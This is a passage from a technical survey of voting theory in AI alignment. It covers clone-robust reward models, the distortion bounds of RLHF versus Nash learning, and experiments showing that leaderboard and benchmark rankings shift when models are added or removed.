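- No response that was already present has its reward changed by more than δ.

This is stricter than the usual condition for clones in voting, which applies only to the winner. Standard reward learning fails it. In the five-voter example, suppose the data contain A, B, C and three near-copies of B, which labellers treat as equal to B. C is then one-sixth of the responses, below the one-fifth threshold, so adding the copies moves A's reward above B's.

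The proposed remedy is to give each response a uniqueness weight, which is the chance that a point drawn at random from the space of all possible responses is closer to that response than to any other in the dataset. If the space is a line from 0 to 1, with A at 1/6, B at 1/2 and C at 5/6, each response has a weight of 1/3. If developers add a near-copy of B at 0.51, B and the copy get weights of about 0.17 each, and the weights of A and C barely change.

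The method multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a small penalty for large rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the result is robust to approximate clones if win rates change gradually across the space. The fit still follows a Borda count, with the weights as the comparison distribution. In the example with three near-copies of B, the copies share B's original weight, C keeps a weight of about one third, and B stays ahead of A.

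Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers to one prompt, using language models as annotators and neural networks to approximate the rewards. Adding clones changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. This supports the theorem in a realistic setting, but a test with one prompt and artificial annotators cannot establish how large the benefit would be in ordinary training.

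The method keeps the Borda winner stable when copies appear, even if that winner loses to another response head to head. It does not protect against the removal of a distinct response. When A, B and C are far apart and have equal weights, B comes first. If C is removed, A and B share the whole space, and A comes first.

The theorem also doesn't cover every clone in the voting sense. In the five-voter election, C is a clone of B in that sense. If C lies beside B in the space, A might have a weight of one half, and B and C one quarter each. C's weight is still above one fifth, so B still beats A. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that labellers split almost evenly between nearly identical responses, and all five voters prefer B to C.

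The weights also depend on how developers represent responses as points, how they measure distance, and which space they draw the random points from. If one representation gives C a weight of 15% and another gives it 30%, the same comparisons produce opposite rankings of A and B. Halpern and colleagues note that developers then have to specify when responses count as close, instead of having to detect duplicates.

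### Changing the mix of comparisons to protect unanimity

When a reward model scores responses from their features, it can rank a response below one that every voter considers worse. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether developers can fix this while still training the model by minimising a loss. Their voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which ranks responses by a weighted sum of features.

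Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with an analysis of clones and a reweighted loss that enforces both unanimous preferences and majority rankings. *Enforcing Axioms* itself guarantees only unanimity, and attributes the reweighting for clones to Procaccia and colleagues. Dong and colleagues may have been describing an earlier version. The guarantee applies only when rewards are weighted sums of features and the dataset is idealised, so that the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length.

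More flexible reward models do not solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited parameters. Polynomial rewards can also fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking.

For the logistic loss, a symmetry argument shows why the idealised dataset helps. Each voter's weights on the features can be represented as a vector of length one. If the compared responses differ equally in every direction, each voter's comparisons move the fitted weights exactly along that voter's vector, so the fitted weights point in the direction of the average vector. If every voter's weights favour a over b, the fitted weights do too.

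A ranking based on the average of voters' weights can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of voters care only about feature 1 and 40% care only about feature 2, so the fitted weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. Response a is one unit better than b on feature 1 and two units worse on feature 2. The 60% prefer a, but b gets the higher reward because it loses 3 on feature 1 and gains 4 on feature 2.

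In this ideal case, removing a response does not change the order of the others, as long as developers restore the even mix of comparisons afterwards. The fitted weights depend only on the voters. The method passes the removal test much as range voting does, with the features providing something like a grade for each response.

But the grades depend on the scale of the features. If developers double the numbers that represent feature 1 and rebalance the comparisons, the trade-off between the original units becomes 3 to 1 and a moves ahead of b. A finite list of responses also cannot supply differences equally in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy present the result as a reason to study how developers select and reweight comparisons, not as a finished training method.

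### Average welfare in the worst case

A rule that resists removal could still leave users dissatisfied. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by the average utility that users receive. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing x over y = σ(η × (utility of x − utility of y)).

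The number η measures how reliably users choose what they value more. At η = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

The distortion of a method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the achievable average utility. The results below are for unlimited comparisons and large η.

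| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most of order η² | At least exponential in η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |

Without a limit, RLHF chooses the Borda winner and Nash learning chooses the maximal lottery. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, so Nash learning's guarantee is the best possible. If users make several comparisons, the same lower bound applies to a broad class of methods that includes RLHF and Nash learning.

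Nash learning's advantage over RLHF is larger when training must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Each method is then compared with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee for every reference policy and every limit. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, no bound in terms of η holds. Under a limit, the sizes of the fitted rewards, not only their order, affect the result, so the Borda ranking no longer determines the outcome.

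None of the bounds in the unlimited case grows with the number of responses. In the traditional version of the problem, where voters never make mistakes, even randomised voting rules have a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. Inconsistent choices help because they contain some information about how strongly users prefer one response to another. The closer a user is to indifference, the more random their choices are.

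These are worst cases, so they don't show which method gives higher welfare in a typical population. Gölz and colleagues also consider one prompt at a time and assume that the trained model can assign any probability to each response. Their results support Nash learning for reasons separate from the removal test, but only under these assumptions.

### What following the majority can cost

The worst case for Nash learning involves a minority with intense preferences. Let η = 5, and suppose a tenth of users value response b at 1 and response a at 0. The others value a at 0.05 and b at 0. The minority almost always chooses b, while the others choose a 56% of the time. Response a therefore wins 50.7% of comparisons, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and Nash learning always produces it. Its average utility is 0.045, compared with 0.1 for b.

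RLHF makes the same choice, because with two responses the Borda winner is the majority winner. No one can detect the mistake from the comparisons alone, because a win rate of 50.7% could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers a.

Under both RLHF and Nash learning, a response's probability jumps from zero to one when its support rises from just under half to just over half. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this gives all the probability to a response with a bare majority, however strongly the minority feels. They propose that each response's probability should at least roughly reflect the share of people who rank it first.

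Pairwise data do not always reveal the share of people who rank each response first, but that share cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate against any rival. In the five-voter election, this gives upper limits of 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so they are the exact shares. A policy that followed them would produce A 60% of the time and B 40%, with or without C, so it would not always choose the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues' method has an adjustable setting that trades proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner.

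The sudden change at 50% also explains why maximal lotteries are vulnerable to approximate clones, although exact copies do not affect them. Suppose 50.2% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Developers then add A′, a slight rewording of A. If 50.2% prefer A′ to A and 50.2% prefer B to A′, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to one third. Halpern and colleagues note that such jumps are possible however similar the clone is. Uniqueness weights prevent these jumps for a reward model, whose scores change gradually with the win rates.

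Training on pairwise preferences also means giving up a single score for each response. A reward model can score 100 responses separately, while a pairwise model needs up to 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair. However, the pairwise model can represent a majority cycle, which a reward model cannot. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting reward model gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison.

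## Measurements on AI leaderboards, benchmarks and reward models

The last two sections showed that adding or removing a candidate can reorder the others. To measure how far this moves real rankings of AI models, researchers have deleted models from public voting data, or added copies of them, and fitted the ranking again. Models typically move by a few places and occasionally by ten or more. Some of this movement is chance, because deleting a model also deletes all its votes.

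### Removing models from LMArena

LMArena is a public leaderboard where users write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives the Borda order when every pair gets the same number of votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied a public LMArena dataset with more than 100,000 votes on 55 models.

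They first removed whole families, such as all of Anthropic's Claude models, and refitted the ranking. They then compared each remaining model's place in the new ranking with its place in the full one, not counting the removed models. Otherwise, a model would appear to rise whenever a better one was removed. For each model, they identified the families that helped and hurt it most. The presence of such a family moved models by up to one to four places, in either direction.

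The Claude family had the widest influence, causing the largest fall for 12 models and the largest rise for 10. Fleisig and colleagues think this is because the strongest Claude model was in 14,000 comparisons, while the next most compared model was in 10,000. Some models ranked higher because of other models in their own family. For example, the presence of Google's other Gemma models raised one Gemma variant by two places.

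Single models had smaller effects, but these were common. For 42% of the models, the presence of some other single model raised their rank by at least one place. This figure combines the effects of different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the strongest effect, raised six models by one to three places.

To see how much of this was chance, Fleisig and colleagues also deleted the same number of votes at random. Random deletion explained some of the movement, but the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families caused larger rises than any random deletion did. For single models, they ran five random deletions per removed model and report that "for 38% of models" the real inclusion or removal had a larger effect than random deletion could achieve. It is unclear from the wording whether these 21 of the 55 models are the ones that moved or the ones whose removal moved others.

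Five random deletions are a weak control. Even if removing a model had no effect beyond the loss of its votes, the resulting shift would exceed all five random ones one time in six, ignoring ties. Searching many removals for the one that moves a given model most makes this more likely. The 38% therefore supports the claim that some of the effects are real, but it isn't an estimate of how many are.

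### Three reasons why a rank can move

Deleting votes at random changes ranks because the votes are only a sample of users' preferences. With 100,000 votes on 55 models, each model takes part in about 3,600 comparisons on average. LMArena reports scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The standard error is roughly 6 points for a score based on 3,600 comparisons and roughly 8 points for the gap between two such scores. Deleting 14,000 votes at random, as many as the strongest Claude model had, would typically change that gap by about 3 points, which can easily make two models a few points apart swap places.

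Another reason is that some pairs get many more votes than others. Suppose A beats B in 52% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 65%, and that these win rates are exact. If all three pairs get the same number of votes, B comes first. If A and B meet twice as often as the other pairs, A comes first. Removing C also puts A first. The fitted rankings alone cannot show whether C's removal mattered because of users' opinions or because of how the leaderboard paired the models.

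Both effects are separate from true disagreement among users, which the five-voter election illustrates. If the Bradley–Terry model is true of all users together, removals change results only through noise, so a shift larger than noise is evidence that Bradley–Terry is false for these votes. It could be false because users want different things, because AI models have different strengths on different prompts, or both.

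In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) report a larger shift. They estimated which model's removal would change each ranking most, removed that model and all its comparisons, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot Arena is the earlier name of LMArena.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Share deleted | Other models that moved | Largest shift in places |
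|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 6.2% | 28 | 10 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6.2% | 25 | 5 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 14.1% | 2 | 2 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 23.2% | 5 | 2 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 30.3% | 0 | 0 |

In the first dataset, 28 of the 63 remaining models changed rank, and the membership of the top ten changed by five. But the rank correlation that Oyarhoseini and colleagues report implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of models changed order. These pairs probably had similar scores.

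These are close to worst cases because the removed model had the largest predicted effect. The human-vote dataset also has only about 1,800 comparisons per model, half as many as the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, so its scores are noisier. This may partly explain why the largest shift was ten places rather than four.

The share of comparisons deleted along with a competitor poorly predicts how much the ranking of the others will change. Removing one model from MT-Bench deleted nearly a third of the comparisons but left the order of the other models unchanged. In a dataset of basketball games that Oyarhoseini and colleagues used for comparison, removing one team deleted only 0.5% of the games but changed the positions of 27 of the other 49 teams, one of them by 13 places. They found that the best predictor of a competitor's influence was how well connected it was to the others. If two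 groups of competitors rarely meet, the results of a few competitors that have played both groups can determine how the groups rank against each other.

### Adding copies, and a harmonic correction

Fleisig and colleagues also tested adding models. For each target model, they looked for the other model whose duplication would help the target most, then added ten copies of it, each with the same results against existing models as the original. One target rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th, while most rose between one and seven places.

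The Borda formula explains why adding ten copies of one model can change the ranking. If all models are equally common, one model makes up 1/55 of the comparison distribution, or 1.8%. With ten copies added, the model and its copies make up 11/65, or 17%. Suppose b leads a by half a percentage point in average win rate. If a's win rate against the copied model is more than 2.75 points higher than b's, the copies put a ahead. Because models differ in their strengths, at least one of the 54 candidates for copying often meets this condition.

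The targets that rose most tended to have many other models within 50 Elo points above them. When scores are this close, a small gain moves a model up many places, so a large change in rank need not mean a large change in estimated quality.

Collecting more votes does not solve this problem. Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter of its original size to double, and adding ten copies moved models at least as far in the larger versions as in the smaller ones. They made the larger versions by resampling existing votes, so the result is more a check on the arithmetic than evidence of what new votes would show. In theory, too, copies change the ranking even when every win rate is exact.

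The ten copies are hypothetical. Developers do release many versions of the same model, but those versions differ, and leaderboard operators can refuse near-duplicates.

As a remedy, Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's points (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). LMArena has no complete ranking from any voter, so they first ranked the models by how many others each one beats head to head. A win by the model in place r of that ranking then gets the weight

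(1 − β) + β/r,

where β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0, every win counts equally and the result is the usual fit. The table gives the highest rise that ten copies can produce, as an average over target models and for the most affected one. The last column shows how far the correction itself changes the original ranking, calculated from the rank correlations in the paper.

| β | Average best rise in places | Largest rise in places | Pairs of models in a different order from the usual ranking |
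|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 7.4% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but increases the average from 2.74 to 2.81. At full strength, the correction makes the average much worse. One likely cause is that the weights also depend on which models are listed. Ten copies that beat a model push it down ten places in the preliminary ranking, which reduces the weight of all its wins.

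### Benchmarks that combine many tasks

Many AI benchmarks test models on a set of tasks, without human votes, and combine the results. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the models by score. A common way to combine these rankings is the mean win rate, which is the share of listed models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. Without ties, this gives the same order as the Borda count.

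The five-voter election could therefore be a benchmark with five tasks. If each model's tie with itself counts as a win, B has a mean win rate of 80% and A has 73%. If the benchmark's organisers drop C, A leads B by 80% to 70%, although neither model's performance has changed.

Zhang and Hardt showed in 2024 that adding irrelevant models can reorder the others on benchmarks of this kind. They used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. If all the tasks ranked the models identically, removing a model could not reorder the others, but there would be little reason to have more than one task.

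*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a case near the top of a ranking. It uses HELM, a project that evaluates language models on several measures, and takes its results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy, response time and output length serve as the voters. For high school world history, the paper orders the 15 most accurate models with complete data by their average rank on the three measures, then adds Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15.

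| Place | Without Llama 2 | With Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 (0613) |
| 2 | GPT-4 (1106) | GPT-4 (1106) |
| 3 | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5 |
| 4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |

Llama 2 came last, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on response time and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. On accuracy it ranked below both, so their accuracy ranks stayed the same. Adding one model can change the gap between two others by at most one place on each measure, so Claude 3 Opus must have had a very small lead over GPT-3.5 in total rank.

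*Beyond Arrow* reports reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. Models that produce a reversal are therefore easy to find, but the count does not measure how often a newly released model would cause one. With only three voters, average ranks are also often close or tied.

Pairwise majority counts rank one model above another if it does better on most of the measures or tasks. They avoid these reversals but can form cycles. In the formal logic subject, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched through groups of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

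Although most subjects contained at least one cycle, majority counts gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the many selections of models and measures tested, compared with 67% for random rankings. But many of those selections included several nearly identical measures of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure falls to 81%.

In a separate test on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, *Beyond Arrow* compared seven classification methods by accuracy and by computation time in training and testing. On 40 of 80 datasets the majority results formed a full ranking, and on another 21 they contained a cycle but one method still beat all the others. A Condorcet winner therefore existed on 61 datasets (76%), close to the 74% for online polls but well below the almost 100% for political elections.

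The measured scores also contain noise. Gordienko and colleagues tested this by resampling the MMLU questions. Among cases that started with a consistent ranking, the original majority winner still beat every other model in an average of 87% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

A benchmark's organisers may care about weaknesses other than dependence on the list of models. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of the ranking. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and doesn't affect its other scores. The table gives the number for the median model on MMLU, with 22 models, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models.

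| Rule | MMLU, of 57 tasks | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 tasks | Order of two models depends on the others listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 | No |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | No |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | No |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | Yes |

The mean win rate is the hardest of the four to rig in this way, although it is the only one that violates independence. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half of the tasks beats or ties with every rival. Under the mean win rate, it also has to place well on the remaining tasks. Training on test questions and adding extra models exploit different weaknesses, so protecting against one doesn't protect against the other.

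Both benchmarks had a Condorcet winner, so cycles didn't affect first place. The list of models also matters in practice on BIG-Bench Hard, where the 4,507 models came from only 718 accounts, about six each on average, and many were close variants. Under the mean win rate, each variant counts as another opponent, so a model gains more from beating a heavily copied model than from beating a unique one.

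According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, HELM first used the mean win rate because its tasks use measures with different scales, which are hard to average. In 2025, a newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared. A mean score passes the removal test for the same reason range voting does, but it requires a point on one task to be worth as much as a point on another.

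### Maximal lotteries on leaderboard votes

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, calculated a maximal lottery from recent LMArena votes, and it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ties aside, this happens only when the model is the Condorcet winner, so removing any other model would not have changed the result, provided the remaining votes stayed the same.

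Their own concern was the mix of voters. They grouped the votes by prompt language and found that the groups often disagreed. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. A winner among all users could therefore perform poorly for speakers of some languages.

Khalaf and colleagues proposed a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate against any opponent when the groups' shares can vary. With full protection for every language group, it spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. When tested on votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served groups. Results were similar on HUMAINE, another collection of comparisons, where they grouped annotators by ethnicity.

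These experiments vary the voters' weights but keep the same list of models, so they don't test what happens when a model is removed. Khalaf and colleagues do prove that adding an inferior version of a model, one that does no better than the original against any opponent, leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. But an example with two groups shows that robust lotteries lose a guarantee that maximal lotteries have.

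| Contest | Win rate in group 1 | Win rate in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 55% |
| B over C | 75% | 40% |
| C over A | 70% | 25% |

If the lottery has to protect both groups fully, it picks A with probability 60%, B with 40% and C never. Its lowest win rate is 48%, against A in both groups and against C in group 1. It includes B because B does better than A against C in group 1. Although the lottery never picks C, removing C changes the result. The lottery then always picks A, because A beats B in both groups. An ordinary maximal lottery on the combined votes of two equal groups would pick A with or without C.

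### Retraining a reward model

Reordering a leaderboard doesn't change the models on it. To find out whether an irrelevant response changes how a trained system behaves, researchers have to change the training data, refit the reward model and, ideally, train a system on each version. Even if the behaviour changes, it isn't necessarily worse. When opinion is nearly evenly divided between two answers, users may be about equally satisfied with either.

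Two experiments from the previous section come closest to removing a distinct kind of response from a large collection of human comparisons, but neither does so. Procaccia and colleagues refitted rewards after adding clones, but they used one prompt and artificial annotators, and they removed no distinct responses. *Jackpot!* removed a distinct option and retrained the system, but used only three colours and synthetic preferences.

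Such an experiment is harder to design than a leaderboard test. An LMArena model has thousands of comparisons with dozens of opponents, but many preference datasets have only two responses for each prompt, so deleting one leaves nothing to compare with the other. Researchers would have to delete a kind of response across all prompts, such as long answers or those from one generator, and check whether the new reward model orders the remaining responses differently. They would also need the control that Fleisig and colleagues used, deleting the same number of comparisons at random. Two reward models trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random values, so researchers would need to train each version several times.

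### Irrelevant options in a single system's choices

Luce's independence shares a name with the voting condition but is tested with different experiments. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested it in Jev, a commercial system that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They measured whether adding an option changes the ratio between the probabilities of two other options, with no voters or aggregation of preferences involved.

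Jev classified texts, such as messages from bank customers, first with the correct label and the strongest wrong label as options, then with a third option added. The experiment measured the change in the log odds between the first two. Jev's answers vary even to the same question, so every question was repeated and the variation between identical calls was subtracted. The test items and the analysis were fixed before the data were collected. The main analysis covers 647 texts for which both labels had received at least 5% in a trial run.

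Every kind of added option changed the odds by more than chance. On the two main datasets, the typical shift in log odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation. A shift of 0.52 turns even odds into 63% to 37%. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, had an effect. With 255 options, the shift reached about 1, which turns even odds into 73% to 27%.

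In one test, Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Under Luce's independence, the correct label's probability should have fallen from 66% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong label, as the second bus does from the first in the example of the train and the two buses. The violation is sensible here, because rewording a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt the right one.

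When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, adding options barely changed the scores, so they nearly satisfied Luce's independence. However, Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.
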